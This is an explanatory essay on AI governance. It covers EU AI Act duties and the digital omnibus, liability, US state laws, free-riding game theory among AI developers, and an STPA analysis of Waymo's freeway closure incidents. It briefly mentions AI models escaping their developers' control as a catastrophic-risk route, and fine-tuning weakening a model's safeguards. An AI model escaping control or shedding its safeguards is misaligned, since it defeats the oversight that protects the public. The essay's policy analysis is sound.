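Under *Article 25* of the European Commission's text, a deployer or any other business takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes an ordinary system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital that configures a general chatbot to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first would become the provider of a high-risk system, and the chatbot's maker would no longer be the provider of that particular system.

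The maker would then have to give the hospital technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and allow it access for testing. But the maker has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. This exception is reasonable, because a company that never meant its chatbot for emergency rooms should not have to prepare documentation for every customer's experiment. However, a single sentence in the maker's terms can leave the hospital with all of a provider's duties and no right to the information it needs to perform them.

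A firm that fine-tunes a model (trains it further on its own data) may also become the provider of a new model. The Commission's guidelines apply this only when the extra training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the firm would need over 10^25, which is also the threshold for systemic risk. Almost no firm will fine-tune on that scale, and one that does has to document only its own changes.

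Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, because even brief fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. Teichmann suggests looking at how far the model's behaviour has changed, or whether the firm has adapted it for a high-risk use. The guidelines do not bind the courts. The threshold affects only the duties attached to the model, so a firm far below it that sells a high-risk product still has every duty of a system provider.

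Such a firm depends on what its suppliers reveal, so Article 25 requires the firm and its suppliers to agree in writing on information, technical access and other help. Suppliers of free, open source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. Read literally, the article requires a developer who posts a free general-purpose model online to make agreements with firms it has never heard of, which seems impractical.

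### What the digital omnibus changed

The high-risk duties have not yet taken effect. Most of them were due on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. The stated reasons were late technical standards and member states' delays in setting up the necessary authorities. The law firm Steptoe points out in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that the omnibus did not defer the duties of model providers. As of December 2026, the upstream duties therefore apply, but most of the downstream ones do not.

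| Institution | Must inform | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Firms that build on the model; regulators on request | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models already on the market) |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Deployers and regulators | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for Annex I products |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | The system's provider and regulators | The same dates as for the system's provider |

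The delay will last longer for many products. A system already on the market when the duties begin stays exempt until its design changes significantly, and one unit sold before that date extends the exemption to later units of the same type and model. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. The exemption rewards companies for launching early and may discourage them from making large safety improvements, since a significant redesign would bring the full set of duties.

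Some changes to the AI Act are permanent. Providers and deployers no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI sufficiently, but they must take measures to support that understanding. The Act no longer directly governs machinery, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to machinery law by August 2028. The Act still directly governs medical devices, though the Commission can limit duties that medical device law already covers equally well.

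The omnibus also made the rules on sharing information stricter. It spelled out the duties of a system's original maker to a new provider, and added AI models to the supplies that need a written agreement. Companies that break these rules will risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the omnibus more cosmetic than real, because it delayed the excessive demands on high-risk systems without removing them. Most of those demands did survive, but the changes to information sharing are substantial.

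### Who pays after an injury

People injured by AI systems in the EU can seek compensation under the revised Product Liability Directive, since the AI Act does not provide it. The directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and makes manufacturers strictly liable for injuries from defective ones. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

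The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, which is difficult when the evidence is on a company's servers. A court can therefore order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company fails to comply. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that the defect or link is likely.

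Several companies can be liable for the same injury. The manufacturer of the finished product is liable, and so is the manufacturer of a defective component in it. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control also counts as a manufacturer. The victim can claim the full amount from any of them.

Courts presume that a product is defective when it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The omnibus delays the high-risk requirements, so claimants cannot use a breach of them to trigger this presumption until the requirements apply.

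The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data. It does not help someone who wrongly loses a job or a loan, and it does not apply to a hospital that merely uses a product carelessly. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier, mainly by letting courts order disclosure and presume a causal link. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so that October. Fault-based claims remain subject to the separate laws of the 27 member states.

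Companies also divide losses among themselves by contract. A developer's terms may forbid certain uses, make the customer responsible for checking outputs, and limit the developer's liability to what the customer paid over the past year. Suppose a firm pays a developer €50,000 a year under such terms, and a court orders the firm to pay an injured patient €2 million. Even if the model's error caused the injury, the firm may recover only €50,000 from the developer.

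Under the directive, no contract can take away the patient's claim, so the patient could sue the developer directly if the model was a defective component. The contract matters most when the patient sues only the firm, or when the firm cannot afford to pay. Small firms have little power to negotiate better terms with the few large developers. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, may publish template contract terms, but nobody has to use them.

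### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

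SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also arise in specified ways, such as through help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. The law lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable and then enforces their promises. It places no duties on firms that adapt the model or hospitals that use it.

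New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that removed this ban and brought the bill close to California's law. New York adds an oversight office within its Department of Financial Services and fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

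Federal politicians have tried to displace state AI laws. A measure in a budget bill would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. That December, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law; only Congress, a court or the state itself can set one aside.

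General law covers some of what these statutes leave out. California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, which rules out one of the excuses Nissenbaum described. Florida and eight other states have sued OpenAI over alleged harms to young users, according to CIVICUS's *AI Governance* (2026), an interview with the researcher Caio Machado.

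The interview mainly concerns Canada, which has no binding AI law. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account months earlier but had not told the police, because her activity did not meet its threshold for reporting users. It has since pledged to change that threshold. Machado objects that the company can change it again, that no independent body can review its decisions, and that the pledge does not bind its competitors. OpenAI also faces 38 lawsuits in a US federal court over the killings. The court may find that OpenAI had a duty to warn, but any such ruling would come after the deaths.

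### A worked example: a wrong dose

Suppose a European firm pays for access to a general-purpose model, fine-tunes it on medical records and sells a product that suggests drug doses. The firm launches the product in mid-December 2026, and a hospital buys it. The model gives a dose in milligrams instead of micrograms, a tired doctor accepts the suggestion, and the patient is seriously injured.

The model developer's duty to give the firm documentation was already in force. If the developer knew from its tests that the model confused units, it arguably should have told the firm, because this limitation matters to customers. But it could reply that the minimum list does not include test results. A developer that had signed the code would have had to respond if the firm asked. The Act did not require the developer to give the hospital or the patient anything.

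The firm was the provider of the product but, in the Commission's view, not of the model, because it used far less than a third of the original computing power. Software that recommends doses is normally a medical device, so medical device law already required the firm to show that the product was safe and to give the hospital proper instructions. The AI Act's high-risk duties for such products begin in August 2028, but this product will be on the market by then, so the firm will stay exempt unless it changes the design significantly. If the firm intended the product for public authorities, the 2030 deadline applies. The same exemption covers the hospital's duty to appoint competent overseers, though national law already required the hospital to take reasonable care of its patients.

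The patient could sue the firm without proving fault. The developer might also be liable for a defective component, unless it could show that the defect came from the firm's design or instructions. A claim against the hospital would depend on national negligence rules. Whoever paid might then try to recover part of the money from the others, within the limits of their contracts.

Some useful duties would be missing even for a product launched after August 2028. The articles described above do not require the firm to tell the model's developer about the error, although the same error could occur in other products built on the model. Nor does the Act require the hospital to tell the patient that it used AI. That duty covers only decisions made with Annex III systems, and this product is high-risk under Annex I. (National rules on medical consent may still require it.)

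The gap is wider if the firm sells an AI scribe. A scribe whose stated purpose is only to draft notes may not be a medical device, and it would then probably not be high-risk. In that case neither the firm nor the hospital would have the Act's high-risk duties, however late the firm launched the scribe, even though a note with the wrong dose could injure the patient just as badly. The patient could still claim compensation for a defective product under liability law.

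### Does product-safety law suit general-purpose models?

Product-safety law works well for a lift or a pacemaker because the manufacturer knows what the product is for, can test it for that use, and seldom needs to change it after the sale. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, and customers adapt it in ways its developer cannot foresee. Dobbe argues that product standards focus on technical measures and so can never be enough for AI. In his view, people have to define what is safe for the whole system in its setting before deriving requirements for the model, and certifying the model first reverses this order. He also criticises the drafting of the code of practice for assigning technical and non-technical measures to separate working groups, when many hazards come from how the two interact.

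Defenders of the Act can reply that it does not certify general-purpose models as safe. Teichmann describes it as a hybrid that assigns each institution duties according to its control, foresight, benefit and capability. The developer controls training and can foresee general dangers, such as help with malware, while the hospital controls who uses the product and whether anyone checks it. The safety requirements for high-risk uses apply to the complete product and its stated purpose, and the rules for deployers cover staff and training, which are not technical measures. On this reading, the Act already does part of what Dobbe wants.

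The omnibus also introduced a ban that shows product law need not depend on a product's intended purpose. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not market AI systems meant to produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers general image generators if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards, so providers have to guard against foreseeable misuse. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system to produce such material.

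This approach suits harms that a developer can recognise in the output itself, such as an indecent image. Where the danger depends on the setting, as with a drug dose, the Act relies on the firm and the hospital to judge it, and on the developer to tell them what it knows. The defenders' reply is therefore persuasive about the Act's design, but that design depends on developers sharing information, which is where the Act is weakest. Its minimum list of what they must share omits known failures, and an exception lets a developer withhold information by forbidding high-risk use. Nobody can yet say how well the rest works, because the duties of providers and deployers of high-risk systems do not start until 2027 and 2028.

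## Why do institutions that all want safety still provide too little of it?

A developer may hold back what it knows about a model's failures even if it wants its customers' products to be safe. Sharing the knowledge takes staff time and may reduce sales, while most of the benefit goes to others. Similarly, a hospital that investigates an AI scribe's mistakes pays for the investigation, but every other hospital using the scribe can benefit without filing a report.

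Safety is often what economists call a public good, meaning that people can benefit from it without paying and one person's use leaves no less for others. Each institution is therefore tempted to free ride, or leave the work to others. Mengesha (2026) applies this idea to AI companies in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a paper mainly about preparing for emergencies. Firms that slow development, restrict a product or pay for spare capacity bear the costs, while the benefits are spread widely. Mengesha adds that firms prefer vague commitments because these preserve their bargaining power with regulators and competitors.

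### How efforts combine

The harm that free riding does depends on how separate efforts combine. Economists had usually assumed that they add up, but *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other possibilities. Everyone gets only as much protection as the least careful member provides under the weakest-link rule, and as much as the most successful member provides under the best-shot rule. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) applied these rules to computer systems and illustrated them with city walls. A city's defence may depend on the total work of the builders, on the height of the wall at its lowest point, or, if the city has several walls, on the height of the highest one.

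The benefit of incident monitoring is roughly the sum of individual contributions, because each hospital or company that reports its errors adds a little to what everyone knows. Protecting a widely shared secret depends on the weakest link. If five organisations hold copies of a dangerous model, a thief has to break into only one of them, and better security at the other four doesn't prevent the theft. The search for a dangerous flaw follows the best-shot rule, meaning that the most successful single effort determines the result. Once one laboratory finds the flaw and publishes a test for it, the others don't need to search for it.

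A single product can involve all of these. In the wrong-dose example, the developer, the firm and the doctor could each have caught the error, and only one of them needed to, so each had some reason to rely on the others. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that, for this reason, assigning more people to the same check can make a system less reliable.

### Five institutions and one precaution

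Suppose five identical institutions each decide whether to pay 2 for a precaution. They decide once, at the same time, and nobody gets the money back. Each cares only about its own expected gain.

Suppose efforts add up, and each contribution gives each of the five institutions a benefit of 1. An institution that contributes gives up 2 and gets 1 back, so it ends up 1 worse off than if it hadn't contributed, whatever the others do. Nobody contributes, and everyone gets nothing. If all five had contributed, each would have given up 2 and received 5, a gain of 3.

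Now suppose that everyone gains 5, but only if all five contribute. If an institution thinks each of the others will independently contribute with probability *q*, the chance that all four do is *q*⁴. Its expected gain from contributing is 5*q*⁴ − 2, which is positive only if *q* is above about 0.8. If it thinks each of the others is 70% likely to contribute, it expects to lose about 0.8 by contributing; at 90%, it expects to gain about 1.3. Universal contribution and universal inaction are both stable, because no institution gains by changing its choice alone. Five institutions that all want the precaution and trust one another fairly well can therefore still fail to take it.

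Under the best-shot rule, one contributor is enough to give everyone 5. Each institution would rather do the work itself, and net 3, than see it left undone. It would much rather have somebody else do it, and net 5. If nobody has agreed who should act, each may in effect choose at random. The choices are in equilibrium when acting and waiting are equally good:

3 = 5 × (1 − the chance that the other four all wait)

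The chance that the other four all wait is therefore 0.4, so each institution waits with a probability of about 0.8. All five wait about 32% of the time (0.4 × 0.8), and two or more pay for the same work about 27% of the time. The chance that nobody acts rises with the number of institutions, from 16% with two to 36% with ten.

Hirshleifer concluded that the shortage of a public good is considerably milder under the weakest-link rule than under a simple sum, and worse under the best-shot rule. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed this in the laboratory. The result seems to conflict with the 80% figure because the players moved one after another. If the five institutions decide in turn and in full view, the last one sees four contributions and gives up 2 to gain 5. The fourth can foresee this and so contributes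 too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. Organisations that guard a shared secret can seldom see one another's security so clearly.

Having institutions decide one after another doesn't help when their efforts add up, because an institution that contributes still loses 1. Under the best-shot rule, where only the largest effort counts, the earlier institutions leave the work to the last one.

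### When institutions differ

Real institutions differ in how much they stand to lose and how much a precaution costs them. If one of the five gains 3 from each contribution instead of 1, it will contribute alone and the other four will free ride. In Varian's more general model, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost likewise does all the work, even if another could do it more cheaply. A developer with a reputation to protect might therefore be the one monitoring for errors that hospitals could spot at much lower cost.

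When safety depends on the weakest link, the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost decides the outcome. An institution that would gain only 1.5 from a shared secret staying safe will not pay 2 to protect it, even if it is certain that the others will do their part. Varian also shows that when costs vary, adding members makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody for whom care is very expensive. Adding members makes a summed system more reliable, because the group is also more likely to include somebody for whom care is cheap. A long AI supply chain may therefore be good at collecting incident reports but bad at keeping secrets.

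Under the best-shot rule, differences between laboratories can help. If one laboratory clearly has the best tools and the most to lose, everyone, including that laboratory, may expect it to look for the flaw. This may not work if they disagree about which laboratory that is.

### Experiments with a dangerous threshold

In the examples so far, everyone knows how much effort is enough. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg tested what happens when people don't. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in groups of ten and did not mention climate change to them. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1 for a joint project, and every chip paid €0.05 to everyone in the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost about €15. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged an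 amount, neither of which was binding.

When the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss. In half of these 20 groups the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20, which made no significant difference. When the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, none of the 20 groups avoided the loss. These groups proposed higher targets than the others, about 167 chips on average, but contributed fewer than 80.

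The arithmetic explains most of this. With a known threshold, a student who expects the other nine to give 15 chips each can avoid losing €15 by spending €6 on the last 15. With the uncertain threshold, each chip beyond the hundredth lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. Including the €0.05 payment, such a chip is worth €0.20 to the buyer and €2 to the whole group, but it usually costs €1. As in the first of the five-institution examples, contributing helps the group but leaves the contributor worse off.

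*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) then varied the range. Its model predicted that cooperation would fail once the range exceeded 15.8 chips, which is the €15 loss divided by the net cost of a chip (€1 − €0.05).

| Possible thresholds (chips) | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
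|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The figures in the first and last rows match the 2012 paper, so the new evidence is in the middle three rows, and it fits the prediction well. Widening the range of uncertainty slightly, from 10 chips to 20, was enough to end successful cooperation.

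For AI, the threshold might be the level of capability at which developers lose control of a model. Mengesha draws this parallel, but says cooperation collapses when either the location or the consequences of a threshold are uncertain. The 2012 experiment found a collapse only when the location was uncertain. People who disagree about how bad an AI disaster would be might therefore still cooperate if they agreed on where the danger begins.

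Nobody knows where it begins, and AI developers don't even know the odds, as the students did. Developers also compete with one another, while no student profited from another's failure. On the other hand, the students played for real only once, anonymously, and could not punish anyone who broke a pledge. A few large developers deal with one another for years, and governments can intervene.

The size of the loss also matters. By the 2014 formula, a loss of €95 per student would have made full cooperation stable even with the range of 100 to 200 chips, though inaction would have been stable too. Developers who believe that their losses from a disaster would far exceed the cost of precautions could therefore cooperate despite great uncertainty. The experiments give good reason to expect problems with cooperation, but they don't measure how likely AI companies are to fail at it.

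### Commercial rivalry and conditional promises

Rivalry changes the weakest-link example. Suppose a firm wins customers worth 4 if it skips the precaution while the other four take it. Skipping is now better for the firm than taking the precaution, which nets only 3. Trust no longer solves the problem, because the firm gains most from skipping the precaution when it is sure that the others will take it.

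The largest developers acknowledge this problem in their safety policies. In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind stated that its safeguards would protect society only if all relevant organisations had similar ones, and that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Mengesha notes that Anthropic has also reserved the option to lower its safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them.

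These conditions make some sense for deliberate misuse but much less for accidents. A person who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one unguarded model, so a rival's carelessness reduces the value of everyone else's safeguards. But if each powerful model might escape its developer's control, a second careless developer adds a second danger, and the first developer's recklessness doesn't justify that. Such conditions can also let the least careful company set the standard for the rest.

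In 2026 the promises were mostly about slowing down together. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. One of them, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed, which institutions lack when each doubts the others.

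In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to one step regardless of what its rivals did, which was to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have (Amodei, 2026). Limits on the pace of progress would need coordination across the industry, and then between governments. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX and the chair of Google DeepMind all endorsed the general direction within hours. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and suggested that if they did not, the plan was a bid for regulation that would favour them.

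Sacks had a point, because a company with no intention of slowing down can still promise to do so if everybody else does. Steps that a company takes alone, at some loss to itself, are better evidence of its intentions. By its own account, Anthropic had begun working with the outside evaluators by November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, called for shared limits and reported that the company had accepted a competitive disadvantage by pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety.

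Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also argues that a company can benefit from acting alone. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practices. If a contributor in the summed example gained staff or customers worth more than 1, it would contribute without any agreement. This may well work for visible practices that take little money or effort, but the gain is unlikely to make up for what a company loses by delaying a model while rivals release theirs.

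### Which remedy fits which problem

Where efforts add up, somebody has to make contributing worthwhile. In the example, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 per contributor is enough. It would cost a public body a little over 5 and give the five institutions a net gain of 15. For incident monitoring, this could mean paying hospitals for the time they spend on reports. A fine can also work. Varian would impose it on whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply and set it equal to everyone else's losses.

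Making one party pay for every failure doesn't work when safety depends on the weakest link, because the other party can then be careless without paying for it. Varian's solution is a standard of due care, under which a party pays only if it fell short. Each party then also knows how much effort to expect from the others. An institution with too little at stake may need a payment as well. Of five institutions sharing a secret, the one that gains only 1.5 from it would protect it for a payment of a little over 0.5, which the other four could easily afford.

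Assurance that others will contribute is enough only if nobody profits by defecting. In that case, inspectors can provide it by confirming that the others have done their part, and Amodei regards outside evaluators as the key to verifying any promise to slow down. A refund would also work in the example, because contributors who got their 2 back whenever somebody else failed to contribute would risk nothing by going first.

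The best-shot problem calls for naming one body to do the work. Once the five institutions agree which of them will look for the flaw, that institution nets 3 by looking and has no reason to wait for the others. The other four can each pay it 0.4 to share the cost equally. The example optimistically assumes that whoever looks will find the flaw. If searches often fail, a second searcher is worth having, but each should answer for its own results so that neither relies on the other.

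Commercial rivalry requires minimum standards with penalties. A firm that gains 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating will cooperate if defecting also brings a penalty of more than 1. A shared limit without a penalty would be weaker. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed ceilings based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would promise not to pass them until researchers could better understand and monitor AI, but Pachocki gave no level or starting date (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development*, 2026). Such a ceiling would give companies a known number to coordinate on, as the 150 chips did for the students. But the students automatically lost €15 when they fell short, whereas a company that passes an agreed ceiling may lose nothing unless somebody punishes it.

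Barrett and Dannenberg point to treaties that solved the free-rider problem. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that don't join, so they lose more than they save by free riding. AI companies would need governments to impose a similar penalty, and Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. A national penalty also doesn't bind developers abroad. Amodei accepts that democratic countries can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, unless China agrees to slow down too.

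## How can safety duties be mapped across a whole network?

Payments and penalties can make an institution willing to take a precaution, but it also needs to know which precautions are its responsibility and to have the power and information to take them. Nancy Leveson's safety control structure is a diagram of these responsibilities, powers and flows of information. Each box stands for a legislature, regulator, company, driver, program or other entity that sets limits on something else. Downward arrows stand for instructions, such as a law, a permit condition or a command to brake, and upward arrows stand for feedback, such as an accident report or a speed reading.

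Investigators often reconstruct an accident as a chain of events and look for the point of failure. As Dobbe explains, Leveson thinks such chains tend to stop at a faulty part or a careless operator and leave out the conditions that made the failure likely. She prefers to ask which safety limits should have been in place and why nobody enforced them.

She also distrusts estimates that multiply small probabilities. Three safeguards that each fail once in a hundred times will all fail together once in a million times only if their failures are independent. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, observes that organisations often calculate risks this way and then ignore them because the result is so small. Safeguards that share a budget or a piece of software can all fail for the same reason, and a control diagram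 can show some of these shared weaknesses.

### From legislature to operator

The layers in the diagram draw heavily on the work of the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), he placed a dangerous process at the bottom of a stack of decision-makers. Legislatures pass laws, regulators turn them into rules, companies turn the rules into policies, managers turn the policies into plans, and operators carry them out. Reports of what is really happening should travel back up. Different disciplines studied different layers, with lawyers near the top and engineers near the bottom, so few people checked whether an instruction still made sense by the time it reached the operator.

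Rasmussen, as quoted by Dobbe, wanted a separate map for "each particular hazard category". The bodies that keep a driverless car out of roadworks differ from those that protect it from hackers, so a single chart of who reports to whom would serve neither purpose well.

Rasmussen also argued that systems drift towards danger. Managers look for savings, staff look for easier ways to work, and both can find them by trimming safety margins. Skipping one check seldom causes an accident, because other defences still hold, so people notice the saving immediately but not the lost safety. Eventually so few defences remain that an ordinary slip is enough to cause an accident. According to Dobbe, Rasmussen held that defences are especially likely to decay when pressure to cut costs dominates, and that the drift is predictable enough to manage.

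Boeing's 737 MAX shows how business pressure can corrupt feedback. According to Kroll and colleagues, this pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities for a new subsystem. Boeing gave regulators feedback from a different aircraft, a military tanker, and argued that the subsystem's success there was sufficient evidence. The airliner's version had important differences, which nobody explained to pilots.

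### What every controller needs

Following Leveson, Dobbe lists four conditions for control. A controller needs a goal, including the limits it must enforce. It must be able to affect the system and observe its state. It also needs an adequate model of how the system behaves. A thermostat has a target temperature, a switch for the boiler, a thermometer and a built-in assumption that running the boiler warms the room. If somebody leaves a window open, the assumption fails, and the boiler may run all night even though every part works.

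A regulator needs the same four things. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, has public safety as its goal. Rules it adopted in 2026 let it limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. The rules also improve its view of the system by requiring companies to report more about system failures, stranded vehicles, hard braking and collisions. The fourth condition is probably the hardest for the DMV to meet, because it has to judge whether a change to software it did not write will alter how thousands of cars behave in situations nobody has listed.

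Dobbe's criticisms of the Dutch childcare benefits system fit the same list. The system lacked safeguards, which was a failure of its goal, and it did not account for the effect on families, which was a failure of its model. It also relied on illegitimate data, a failure of observation. The tax authority had ample power to act, which made these failures worse.

### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

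In 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, extended its service to freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted, lists six incidents in Phoenix in April 2026 in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs into pre-planned construction zones. An internal safety committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved its awareness of closures.

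On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The company restricted freeway driving again and decided on a recall. It began updating the software on 16 June and returning cars to freeways on 25 June.

The fix did not prevent eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to a later recall described by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car in San Francisco tried to get past a "traffic break", in which highway patrol cars hold back traffic. The officers were clearing debris, according to Potter in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. The car edged towards an opening, hesitated, and rejoined the queue after the officers closed the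 gap.

Waymo updated its software the same day so that its cars would encounter closed lanes less often. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard", and Waymo then stopped freeway driving in its other markets too. A DMV spokesperson told the Associated Press that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem (*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026).

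On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and at the end of the month the only remedy was still to keep the cars off freeways. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closures.

### STPA, step by step

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is Leveson's method for using a control structure to find hazards. In the example below, the events and their stated causes come from Waymo and public officials. The choice of losses and hazards, the suggested failures and the proposed constraints are illustrations, not findings of an investigation.

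Analysts first identify the losses, the outcomes that the people concerned want to avoid. Here, the main loss would be death or injury to a road worker, police officer, passenger or other road user. Analysts could add others, such as delays to an ambulance.

Next they identify the hazards that could lead to those losses. A driverless car could drive through a closed lane where people may be working, or try to pass a police traffic break. It could also stop in a lane with fast traffic, a hazard they include because an overcautious fix for the first two could cause it. A hazard can exist without a loss, so Waymo's point that nobody was hurt does not answer the DMV's complaint that cars kept entering places where workers could have been.

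Analysts then draw the control structure. The table shows the most important links in this case. "Road authority" means the state transport department that runs the freeways and plans closures.

| Link | What should pass along it | How it could fail (illustration) | What Waymo or officials have reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road authority to Waymo | Times and places of planned closures | The schedule arrives late, or the crew starts early | Cars entered planned construction zones in April |
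| Road crew to car | Signs and cones | The software treats cones as obstacles to steer between | Seven cars drove between cones on 18 May |
| Highway patrol to car | Patrol cars holding back traffic | The software treats the stopped line as ordinary congestion | A car tried to pass a traffic break on 6 November |
| Car to Waymo's remote staff | An alert that the car may be in a closure | The car has not recognised the closure, so it sends no alert | Waymo made more remote assistance possible in June |
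| Waymo to the DMV | Reports of incidents | An entry without a crash or hard braking fits no reporting category | The DMV cited "recurring incursions" when it imposed the ban |
| DMV to Waymo | Limits on where cars may drive | The limit comes late, or ends before the fix works | The DMV barred the cars from freeways on 11 November |
| Waymo to NHTSA | Recall reports | The report treats a fix as complete before experience has tested it | Cars entered closed lanes again after the June recall |

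The largest unknown, in the first row, is what closure data the road authority supplied and when. Waymo's June recall report mentions changes that "better identify" planned construction zones but does not include these details, so a missed warning from the road authority is only a possibility.

A fuller diagram would include other bodies, such as the California Public Utilities Commission, which sets the conditions under which driverless taxi companies may charge passengers, as CPUC (2026) explains in a decision on Waymo. Two California regulators have power over the same cars, so an analyst would ask whether a warning to one reaches the other.

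The next step is to check each instruction in the diagram for four ways it could be unsafe. A controller may give a dangerous instruction, fail to give a necessary one, give one at the wrong time, or apply one for too long or not long enough. For example, the software gives the wheels a dangerous instruction if it steers between cones into a closed lane, and it omits a necessary one if it fails to slow down there.

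California's new emergency rules illustrate the problem of timing. Officials can electronically order a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the fleet has two minutes to comply, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Companies that disobey may lose permits, Sierra Daily News adds. Two minutes may be fast enough for a wildfire or a burst water main, but a car at 65 miles an hour covers more than two miles in that time, so the order would hardly help officers who have just begun a traffic break.

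Waymo's second November recall involved a car that followed an officer's directions at an intersection. Something then blocked the officer from view, and a collision followed, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The car may have stopped applying the officer's instruction too soon. A human driver who loses sight of an officer behind a bus usually assumes that an instruction to stop still applies.

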